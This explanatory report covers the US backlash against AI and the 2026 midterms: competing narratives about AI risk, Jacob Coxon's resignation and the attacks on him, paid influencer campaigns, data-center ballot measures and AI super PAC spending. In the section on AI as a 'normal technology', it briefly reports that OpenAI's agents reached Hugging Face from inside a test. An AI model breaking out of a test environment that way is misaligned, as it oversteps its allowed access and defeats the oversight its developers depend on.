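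On jasmi.news, Sun explains the account's appeal using the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's distinction between technologies that enable new work and those that replace existing work. The telescope let astronomers see Jupiter's moons and put few people out of work, whereas the power loom did the work of hand-loom weavers, who fought it. On this view, people judge a technology by what it does to their income, so talk of benefits to consumers in general won't console an illustrator who has lost her clients.

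The evidence on employment is still mixed, so people who expect few job losses can cite the figures so far. Those who expect many usually reply that the figures reflect much weaker systems than the ones now arriving. That is true, but it makes their forecast hard to check in advance.

The account also tends to present layoffs as something the technology does by itself. Employers choose whether to use AI to replace staff or to help them, and governments choose how to tax the gains and support people who lose work. A voter who hears only that AI will take her job may reasonably want to stop AI, although she might prefer shorter hours or a share of the profits if offered them.

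### Billionaires are forcing AI on the public

Sun's "AI populism" is about power more than what the technology can do. The AI populist thinks that out-of-touch billionaires want AI for layoffs and surveillance, and doesn't much care whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are safer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a similar argument in its report *Artificial Power*. It rejects the idea that the industry's chosen path is inevitable and says that following it would disenfranchise large sections of the public "whether or not the technology even works well".

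There is good evidence that a few people have a great deal of influence. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers and a handful of rich individuals gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. Ordinary people have no comparable way to shape AI, and Sun thinks this is why they focus on what they can block locally, such as a data center.

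Opposition to an elite project also wins support across parties more easily than a detailed plan for regulation does, as statements by three politicians show.

- Sanders wrote in October 2025 that the AI and robots of multibillionaires would let companies "wipe out tens of millions of decent-paying jobs".
- Hawley told a conference of nationalist conservatives in September 2025, "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." (Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human limits.)
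- Donald Trump, whose administration promotes AI, wrote in January 2026 that technology companies building data centers must "pay their own way", so that households would not face higher electricity bills.

Sanders sees a class of owners taking workers' wages. Hawley sees an elite with an alien idea of what a human being is. Trump accepted only the complaint about bills, and he wants the data centers built. Politicians can share an opponent and still want different remedies. In 2025 many Republicans opposed a provision in Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, had voted for the bill without noticing the provision, which she called "a violation of state rights". Angela Paxton, a Texas Republican, asked the Senate to remove the provision but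 also wanted her state to regulate lightly. Neither position has much to do with Sanders's concern about wages.

AI populists leave out the people who like using AI. About half of American adults use chatbots, mostly by choice, though people can't opt out of their employer's decisions about AI or a data center built nearby. AI populists also treat all AI companies as one. Sun found that many people she spoke to grouped OpenAI and Anthropic under "Big Tech", even though the two firms back opposing political groups.

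Ordinary people may not hold this worldview. In *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, precariatmusings suggests that most people are angry at elites in general and have no new theory of AI. If so, the anger would outlast any particular AI policy. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, thinks resentment of billionaire executives reaches far more people than concern about AI safety because it is directed at powerful individuals whom democracy barely restrains.

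### The danger is hype, or an excuse for laws that suit the biggest firms

Two accusations are often made together. One is that companies exaggerate AI's power to sell it, which is Lee Vinsel's complaint about "criti-hype". The other is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for the lawyers and testers needed to comply with safety rules, but a start-up cannot, so large companies may have a motive to frighten lawmakers into passing strict rules.

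David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto "czar", made the second accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, about a child who is frightened of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and sees that they are clothes and furniture. Clark wrote that AI is different because the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that he believed were hurting start-ups.

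Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic wanted federal rules and had supported a California safety law written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply answers the specific charge well, since the law's main duties don't fall on the start-ups Sacks wanted to protect, but it does less to address the suspicion that Anthropic favours rules it already follows, which could hurt a rival of similar size.

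*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) describes similar allegations that week from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He and Sacks both suggested that some advocates were acting for themselves or for hidden billionaires, and safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. By November Sacks was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to AI. Fortune (2025) traced the "propaganda money" he complained about largely to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Some of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes, including those caused by AI.

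The financial links are real. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that sides with Sacks, points out that the investor Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In 2025 a fund associated with him recommended grants of $516,000 to Encode AI, $1.635 million to the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project, all of which campaign or publish on AI risk. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing what any of these organizations says. Someone who fears AI might fund both a company he thinks is careful and groups that press for caution.

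The blogger thezvi argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that if AI companies were using fear as marketing, they would not discourage staff from discussing extinction, and their most worried employees would not need to resign to speak. Some employees do speak, including Hubinger, who endorsed Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. The AI industry as a whole clearly isn't pursuing a single strategy of regulatory capture, since so much of its political money goes to opponents of regulation.

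Knowing someone's motives also doesn't tell us whether they are right. If Anthropic profits from rules against a danger, the danger might be imaginary, or the company's founders might have believed it was real. Lawmakers can address the profit motive by checking whom a bill exempts and who will enforce it.

### Restrictions hand victory to China

Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* quotes Taylor Budowich, who runs the Trump-aligned advocacy group Innovation Council Action, as saying "America will win the AI race against China, period." Trump has similarly said that "whoever wins AI wins". The reasoning is that AI will decide economic and military power, that a Chinese lead would be worse for Americans than any harm from American companies, and that rules slow only the side that obeys them.

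This argument has merit. A country that stopped alone would lose ground to those that didn't, and Sun's acquaintances in the industry are probably right that local bans on data centers move some construction abroad. After Coxon's warning, China called American executives' concerns "fearmongering", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. This is some evidence that China would not slow down, but it is weaker than it looks, because a government that might later negotiate has little reason to show worry first.

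The race account leaves out the possibility that AI is dangerous no matter who builds it first. Americans would be no safer if the company that lost control of a system were American. The account also gives little weight to agreements that would bind both countries, and it treats any rule as a large handicap, although requiring a company to report accidents burdens it far less than banning it from training new models. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whose figures thezvi quotes, found that large majorities in both parties favoured immediate government action on AI, even after his firm had reminded them about China.

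Some of the people who warned about China's progress in AI were paid to do it. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* recounts how marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present that progress as a threat. The agencies were working for Build American AI, the non-profit arm of the industry's largest super PAC. They also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she published the story in WIRED.

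Talk of a race with China is hard to reconcile with support for selling it advanced chips. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found what looked like paid campaigns, some praising such sales and others attacking "AI doomers". Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Opponents answer that chips are the main American advantage, and the slogan about winning doesn't help anyone choose between these arguments.

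The industry now mixes this account with competing ones. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes advertisements from the super PAC's non-profit arm that called for AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. Alex Bores, the New York lawmaker the super PAC opposed, said his critics seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

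### AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a careful case against alarm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow process of organisations adapting to use those products. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold similarly over decades, with people keeping control through ordinary means such as audits, limits on access and computer security.

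They propose making society resilient enough to absorb accidents and misuse. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and make any single failure worse. Few politicians campaign on this view, perhaps because gradual change gives voters nobody to blame. Opponents of new laws make a similar argument when they say existing liability rules are enough, but the two scholars favour active preparation and support measures such as incident reporting.

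Their view does not easily account for systems that cause harm before anyone has adopted them. A hospital or bank that adopts AI slowly limits what AI can do there, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside a test, without any customer installing anything. The two scholars could fairly reply that better monitoring would have caught the agents, which makes the case look like a failure of ordinary security. AI companies are also among the quickest to adopt their own systems. Dynamos did not help design better dynamos, so if AI systems speed up AI research itself, the comparison with electricity becomes much less reassuring.

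### The companies' own words

Company leaders supplied much of the language that their opponents now use. Altman, who had warned about superhuman machines in 2015, told an interviewer in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's launch, that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". That May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent, and in January 2026 he warned that AI could create extreme inequality if nothing is done. He has contributed to the accounts about extinction, jobs and billionaires while running one of the companies criticized in them.

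According to jasmi.news, one of Sanders's viral videos consists largely of AI executives speaking for themselves. Sun doesn't think they were lying. She thinks they were talking to investors and recruits, who hear a prediction of mass automation as a reason to invest or join, and that the rest of the public heard it too. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, put a harsher version to her, in which people in the industry talk about threats to humanity and a "permanent underclass", have no real solution, and go ahead anyway.

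The industry blames others for the backlash. Sacks blamed funded propaganda. After the attack on his home, Altman brought up a critical magazine investigation, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" but also said that AI companies needed to do much better.

Advocates and hostile journalists have reached many people, and fear would probably be lower without them. But people who have heard the same warning from Altman and Amodei have less reason to dismiss it as propaganda, and people can be angry about layoffs or electricity bills without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Better advertising also won't solve the problem for a company that wants a calmer public, because its leaders would have to either retract predictions they seem to believe or explain why they are still building AI. OpenAI tried another response in a policy paper published around the time of the attack,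 which floated higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour working week and criticised the concentration of wealth in "firms like OpenAI".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's case shows how these accounts conflict when one person gives a warning. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a language model acquires its basic abilities, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He left two months before his Anthropic shares vested. In the thread he said that neither company was acting responsibly, and he anticipated the accusation of hype by writing, "This is not a marketing stunt."

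The post drew more than 170 million views. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Other news helped keep the story going. When Coxon appeared on PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns* (2026) on 17 September, OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying or unexpected behaviour by its models.

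The Washington Post reported that people on the right had accused Coxon, "with little evidence", of being a plant meant to scare lawmakers. Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, replied that little evidence is still some evidence. Amuse on X wrote that the Wall Street Journal published its article about 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, and that the first three people to share the thread with comments, all within 15 minutes, came from AI policy groups.

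The newspaper's timing shows that somebody briefed a journalist in advance, which is common when a person resigns in protest. Coxon's candour is a more serious question. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he answered, "Not at all." Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes a later report by Pirate Wires, which had an email from the same day in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book an interview for him. The firm also represents Yudkowsky. Two people familiar with the matter said it was working with Coxon. Neither he nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires.

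Coxon told the Post that he had not worked with any organisation before posting. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) argues that this narrower denial doesn't justify the broad one he gave Baier. That criticism is fair, and his "Not at all" to Baier was at best incomplete. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread the post, and he told another interviewer that he had taken advice from members of the AI safety community after deciding to leave.

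The help Coxon received has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, as several of his critics accept. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, repeated the suspicions of the commentator Jordan Schachtel and the investigator Parker Thayer but acknowledged that they did not disprove Coxon's claims. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, saw an orchestrated campaign by a network Coxon already belonged to, but believed his fear was sincere.

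Sacks's better objection was that Coxon had disclosed nothing. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon replied, "No, not yet." He was predicting what competition would lead companies to do. Coxon more or less agrees with Sacks, since he rejects the label of whistleblower and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. But most people had not known about those private fears, and Hubinger, who had no resignation to publicise, confirmed them within an hour and a half.

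### Why people who warn become targets

People who warn about AI face criticism from several sides because each rival account gives a reason to distrust them. People who blame billionaires see them as insiders who were paid to build what they now fear. People worried about China think they are helping a rival, and some commentators on the left dismiss them as unpaid advertisers for the industry. Others hold them responsible for violence. Many of those who warn about AI also campaign for rules that would cost companies money, so their opponents have practical reasons to discredit them.

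Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, tried to find out who was leading the attacks after Coxon resigned. He published his analysis, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), in the group's newsletter, Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the hostile narrative. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that METR, which tests AI systems, deserves suspicion. All nine spiked immediately after the resignation.

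Johnston concluded that much of the campaign came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. The main amplifiers included Innovation Council Action, the super PAC Leading the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Johnston acknowledged that AI safety groups are also numerous and well funded, and that several of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry.

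Johnston's method can show which of the selected accounts posted most, and when. Because he chose accounts that were already pushing the narrative, it cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with industry links. Independent critics would also have produced a sudden rise in criticism after the biggest AI story of the month. Shared talking points suggest coordination but don't prove it, and the same is true for the advocates who shared Coxon's post within minutes. Johnston works for a campaigning group himself, though he writes that the accusation fits the accusers as well as their targets.

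Political groups on both sides are hard to scrutinize. Innovation Council Action, which Sacks endorsed, announced plans to spend $100 million, but almost three months later Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* could find no recorded election spending. The group does not have to name its donors. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found deleted pages on the group's website that called concerns about jobs, energy and safety "hoaxes". Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that Public First Action, which wants more safeguards and whose top policy issue is accountability and transparency, had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs.

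Model Republic's follow-up in November offered firmer evidence of payment. Philip Dowdell followed shortened links in posts on X and found that they passed through a tracking address that appeared to belong to Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks. More than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles on AI, most without disclosing it. Some campaigns promoted the work of Schachtel, whom Dowdell identified as Innovation Council Action's senior policy adviser. The links don't reveal who paid Urban Legend, which declined to comment.

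METR became a target partly because Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which could give METR real influence. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR over its chief executive's support for open borders and its work with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither point concerns the quality of METR's tests. More useful questions are who pays an evaluator, who chooses it and whether it can publish findings the company dislikes.

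Some of the hostility may have come from fake opponents. Lorenz and Johnston linked Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". Two weeks before the firebombing of Altman's home, "John Doomer" replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Anyone who took the account for a real AI safety advocate would have had good reason to think the movement was dangerous.

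## How did AI become an issue in the 2026 US elections, and what did it decide?

AI became an election issue mainly through data centers, because voters could accept or refuse a building near their homes but had no direct say over AI itself. AI executives and investors also spent heavily on congressional races, some to prevent regulation and some to promote it. The vote on 3 November settled around 40 local disputes and made some of the industry's donors more cautious. AI probably also changed some votes for Congress, but voters were already turning against Donald Trump's party over prices and Trump himself.

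### From local disputes to the ballot

Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the political risks of data center projects, published a much-quoted count of local opposition in *Q1 2026* (2026). It found that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported from the same research that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months.

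The number of opposition groups then grew more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reported the firm's new estimate of 843 groups for April to June, only ten more than in March. The value of the affected projects fell by almost half, although one very large project can greatly change such a total. Both totals include delayed projects as well as abandoned ones, and a delayed data center may still open.

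State politicians filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. By September, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), some governments were restricting data centers before any developer had proposed one.

In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local measures in four states. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reported that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The side that wanted limits lost only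 in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. Other outlets counted up to 47 measures, probably because they treated recalls and groups of zoning questions differently.

About half the measures were in Ohio, which has more than 200 data centers. The margins below come from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

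| Place | What voters decided | Share for limits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | Restrictions | 87 |
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban on data centers above 25 megawatts | 80 |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Rejection of four zoning changes for data centers | about 80 |
| Joliet, Illinois | Restrictions | nearly 80 |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban on large facilities | 79 |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban | nearly 77 |
| Hubbard, Ohio | Ban | 77 |
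| Urbana, Ohio | Ban | 76 |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban | about 67 |

Voters in Piqua also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a data center for Meta the year before.

These votes restrict future building more than current building. Many measures apply only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Most Ohio projects that already have permits will go ahead. The National Law Review told investors that existing data centers might command higher rents, since new limits protect them from competition.

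The places that voted were not typical of the country. Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures, so opponents often chose where the votes took place. But national polls find large majorities against nearby data centers, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, said Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way.

It is harder to tell how many people were voting against AI. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centers. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned environmental damage, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its makers. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida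 for the group Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. He saw data centers as one more kind of pollution that companies put in Black neighbourhoods, an objection that would apply equally to a warehouse or a power plant.

Dislike of AI still made data centers harder to defend. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call them "soulless" places where nobody works. When he explained that the centers also run Netflix and satellite navigation, some answered that those services already worked well, so no more centers were needed.

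### The industry's two networks

Two rival parts of the AI industry paid for much of the advertising about AI policy in congressional races. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman each gave it $25 million. They have an interest in the outcome because a company that sells one product across the country would rather follow one mild federal rule than many different state ones, and investors gain when such companies grow quickly.

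Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections, but the donation may free other donors' money for campaigning. The suspicion of regulatory capture applies to this money too.

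Each network promotes AI and has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok chatbot, spent far more on his own, over $445 million according to the same article and $474 million according to Capital B, though he was backing Republicans in general as well as AI.

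Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC backed by labour organisations, calls itself a group of workers and activists. Unlike the two big networks, it campaigned against the AI industry as a whole. It spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had helped win her primary. She lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. The method is to raise a very large fund, spend heavily against a few politicians who want strict rules in the hope that their defeats will frighten the others, and support friendly politicians in both parties.

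Alex Bores was an obvious first target because, as a member of the New York State Assembly, he had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on safety at companies building the most advanced AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary was the decisive contest. Leading the Future began campaigning against him half a year before the vote and eventually spent more than $8.1 million. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries.

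Bores came second in June, but the result doesn't show that supporting regulation lost him votes. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Democratic voters weren't choosing between regulating AI and leaving it alone. Supporters of Leading the Future saw the result as a defeat for the author of a strict state law. Bores's side had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, however, so he should have won if money had decided the race.

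The campaign against Bores had mixed effects as a warning to other politicians. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law, both won seats in the House in November with help from Public First. The campaign also mobilised AI safety advocates and angered many of OpenAI's own employees. Brockman then dropped a second planned donation of $25 million. In mid-October Ron Conway, an investor and the only named Democrat among Leading the Future's funders, distanced himself from the group and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

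### Why the industry's results looked like both victory and defeat

Carson called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though Leading the Future could point out that most of its candidates had won. Both claims are based on accurate counts of different things.

| Source | Whose money | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future | 48 congressional candidates | 41 elected, two races undecided |
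| NDTV Profit | Public First | 17 congressional candidates | 10 elected |
| White | Crypto and AI groups together | 12 competitive races | their side lost 9 |
| Sledge | AI networks only | Direct spending up to late October | 5 percent went to contested general elections |

Leading the Future's win record mostly reflects where it chose to spend. It put about $10 million into the general election, largely in seats its candidates were almost certain to win. The writer Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political money, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, since a small donation to a sure winner earns goodwill and improves the group's record. A group that supports candidates in closer races will lose more of them, so Public First's lower win rate does not mean it is less effective.

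The count of defeats in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, is the most damaging to the industry, but most of the money spent in the nine lost races came from crypto. AI groups supplied about $7 million of the roughly $76 million that White lists for those races. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million in the Ohio Senate race alone, trying to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown. White's descriptions of the Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin defeats mention no AI money. In Alabama the AI money came from Public First, the network that favours regulation, and went into the primary. So not all nine defeats show voters rejecting candidates who opposed AI rules.

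The same difference explains why White found most of the money in competitive races while Sledge found almost none there. According to White, *Election results*, super PACs had put $112 million into the general election, including $92.4 million in races that forecasters rated as close. More than four-fifths of that $92.4 million was crypto money in the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races. Sledge left crypto out and divided by everything the AI networks had spent, including $50.7 million on primaries, which makes the general election look smaller still. He published on 29 October, before the final days of campaigning, so the eventual share may be somewhat higher than 5 percent.

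Most of the money that AI groups spent on losing candidates went to South Carolina. In the last weeks of the campaign, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you", which may be true, but many other Republicans also did much worse than Trump had. In Kansas, a group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group spent only $81,000 supporting the Republican senator, Roger Marshall, who also lost.

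Backing sure winners may still help Leading the Future. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the industry needs fewer allies to block a bill than its opponents need to pass one. Those allies are not always reliable, though. The group spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favour of the state AI regulation that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

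### How candidates used the issue

Candidates mostly talked about data centers as a matter of money and power. Brown called his opponent in Ohio, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and blamed him for tax breaks to developers. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee warned earlier in the year that data centers were an "anchor" around Husted's neck. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and attacked the billionaires behind the industry. Several Democrats running for the House in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin made similar arguments.

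Fewer candidates brought up extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did so in his victory speech and tied it to resentment of the rich. "Tech titans build bunkers", he said, while warning that what they are creating could end humanity. The line combines two accounts of AI danger that activists often present separately, so it can also appeal to listeners who doubt that AI will kill anyone.

Republicans had to choose between Trump and their own voters. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going out, and Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only". Abbott lost, as did Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Texas Senate seat, who had also changed his position. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat,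 also became more sceptical of data centers, and he won by about 22 points. The results for these three candidates followed party, even though all three had shifted in the same direction.

Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, said after the election that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. The message offered little to voters complaining about their electricity bills.

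### What the exit polls asked

The exit poll results on AI that NBC, CBS and CNN each reported came from one survey, so they don't independently confirm one another. According to AP, the research firm SSRS conducted the survey for AP, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News, NBC and MS Now. SSRS planned to interview about 75,000 voters in all 50 states online and by phone, starting in late October, and another 25,000 or so in person, mostly at polling places in 15 states on election day. It recruited some of the online participants through advertising instead of at random, then adjusted the combined sample to match the electorate.

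CNN reported that 57 percent of voters said AI would mostly hurt society and 24 percent said it would mostly help. The Bloomberg article in NDTV Profit cited NBC as reporting that two-thirds expected harm. Both figures came from the same survey, so the gap does not reflect a difference in opinion. It may come from how the networks handled the 19 percent who gave neither answer, since excluding them would raise CNN's 57 percent to 70. Pollsters also revise their figures as they weight the sample to the actual vote.

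The survey also asked voters how much various issues mattered to their vote for Congress. Besides the 23 percent who called AI and data centers crucial, 33 percent called them a major factor, and the total of 56 percent supports the headlines saying that more than half of voters cared. But voters could call any number of issues important, and about 90 percent gave one of those two answers for corruption and for the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centers, so someone worried about losing a job to software and someone worried about a noisy data center could have given the same answer.

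Buchanan said that AI was "literally the bottom option" in Cygnal's post-election poll, with one percent of respondents naming it as what drove their vote. His figure is compatible with the exit poll, since an issue can matter to many people and be the top issue for very few. But when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, Cygnal's respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

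### Did AI change the result?

CBS News reported that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats. This doesn't show that data centers caused those votes, because Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to oppose the buildings.

In an August survey reported in The Conversation, 48 percent of people who opposed local data centers intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This is the best available evidence that AI moved votes, but the researchers claim only that the Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. The vote choice may have come first, if people who were angry at Trump for other reasons turned against the data centers he was promoting. The survey also measured voting intentions in August, not votes in November.

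NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a larger advantage. In a post-election poll by Hart Research for the campaign group Climate Power, voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points. Climate Power wants politicians to see data centers as a winning issue, and voters who prefer a party on one issue don't necessarily vote for it for that reason.

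Explanations other than AI have more support. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration enforcement had gone too far and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. Inflation had caused most of them hardship, and those who said their finances had worsened over two years favoured Democrats. Only 38 percent approved of Trump, according to another CBS News (2026) report on the exit poll. In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center reported that Democratic supporters had been more interested in the election and more likely to turn out, and that polls had still underestimated the party's margin in most of the big statewide races.

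Democrats also had a historical advantage. The president's party has lost House seats in almost every midterm election since the Second World War, a pattern that long predates ChatGPT. In 2018, during Trump's first term, Democrats won the House with margins among women similar to those of 2026.

Many Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican, which also weakens the AI explanation. The August survey found that 52 percent of Republicans did not want a data center in their community. If the issue were strong enough to overturn party loyalty, it should have changed more of their votes. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting". His group is friendly to the industry, but the exit polls mostly support him on control of Congress.

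Kovacevich's view takes less account of the overlap between AI and the cost of living. Chris Johnson, a Republican strategist on energy, said data centers were not the most salient issue but had become part of the argument about affordability because of energy prices. A voter angry about her electricity bill might tell a pollster that the cost of living decided her vote, even if a candidate's attacks on data centers had persuaded her whom to blame. No published poll can measure how often that happened. Even a few such voters could have decided a very close race, but Democrats won Texas and South Carolina in a year when they gained almost everywhere.

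### After the vote

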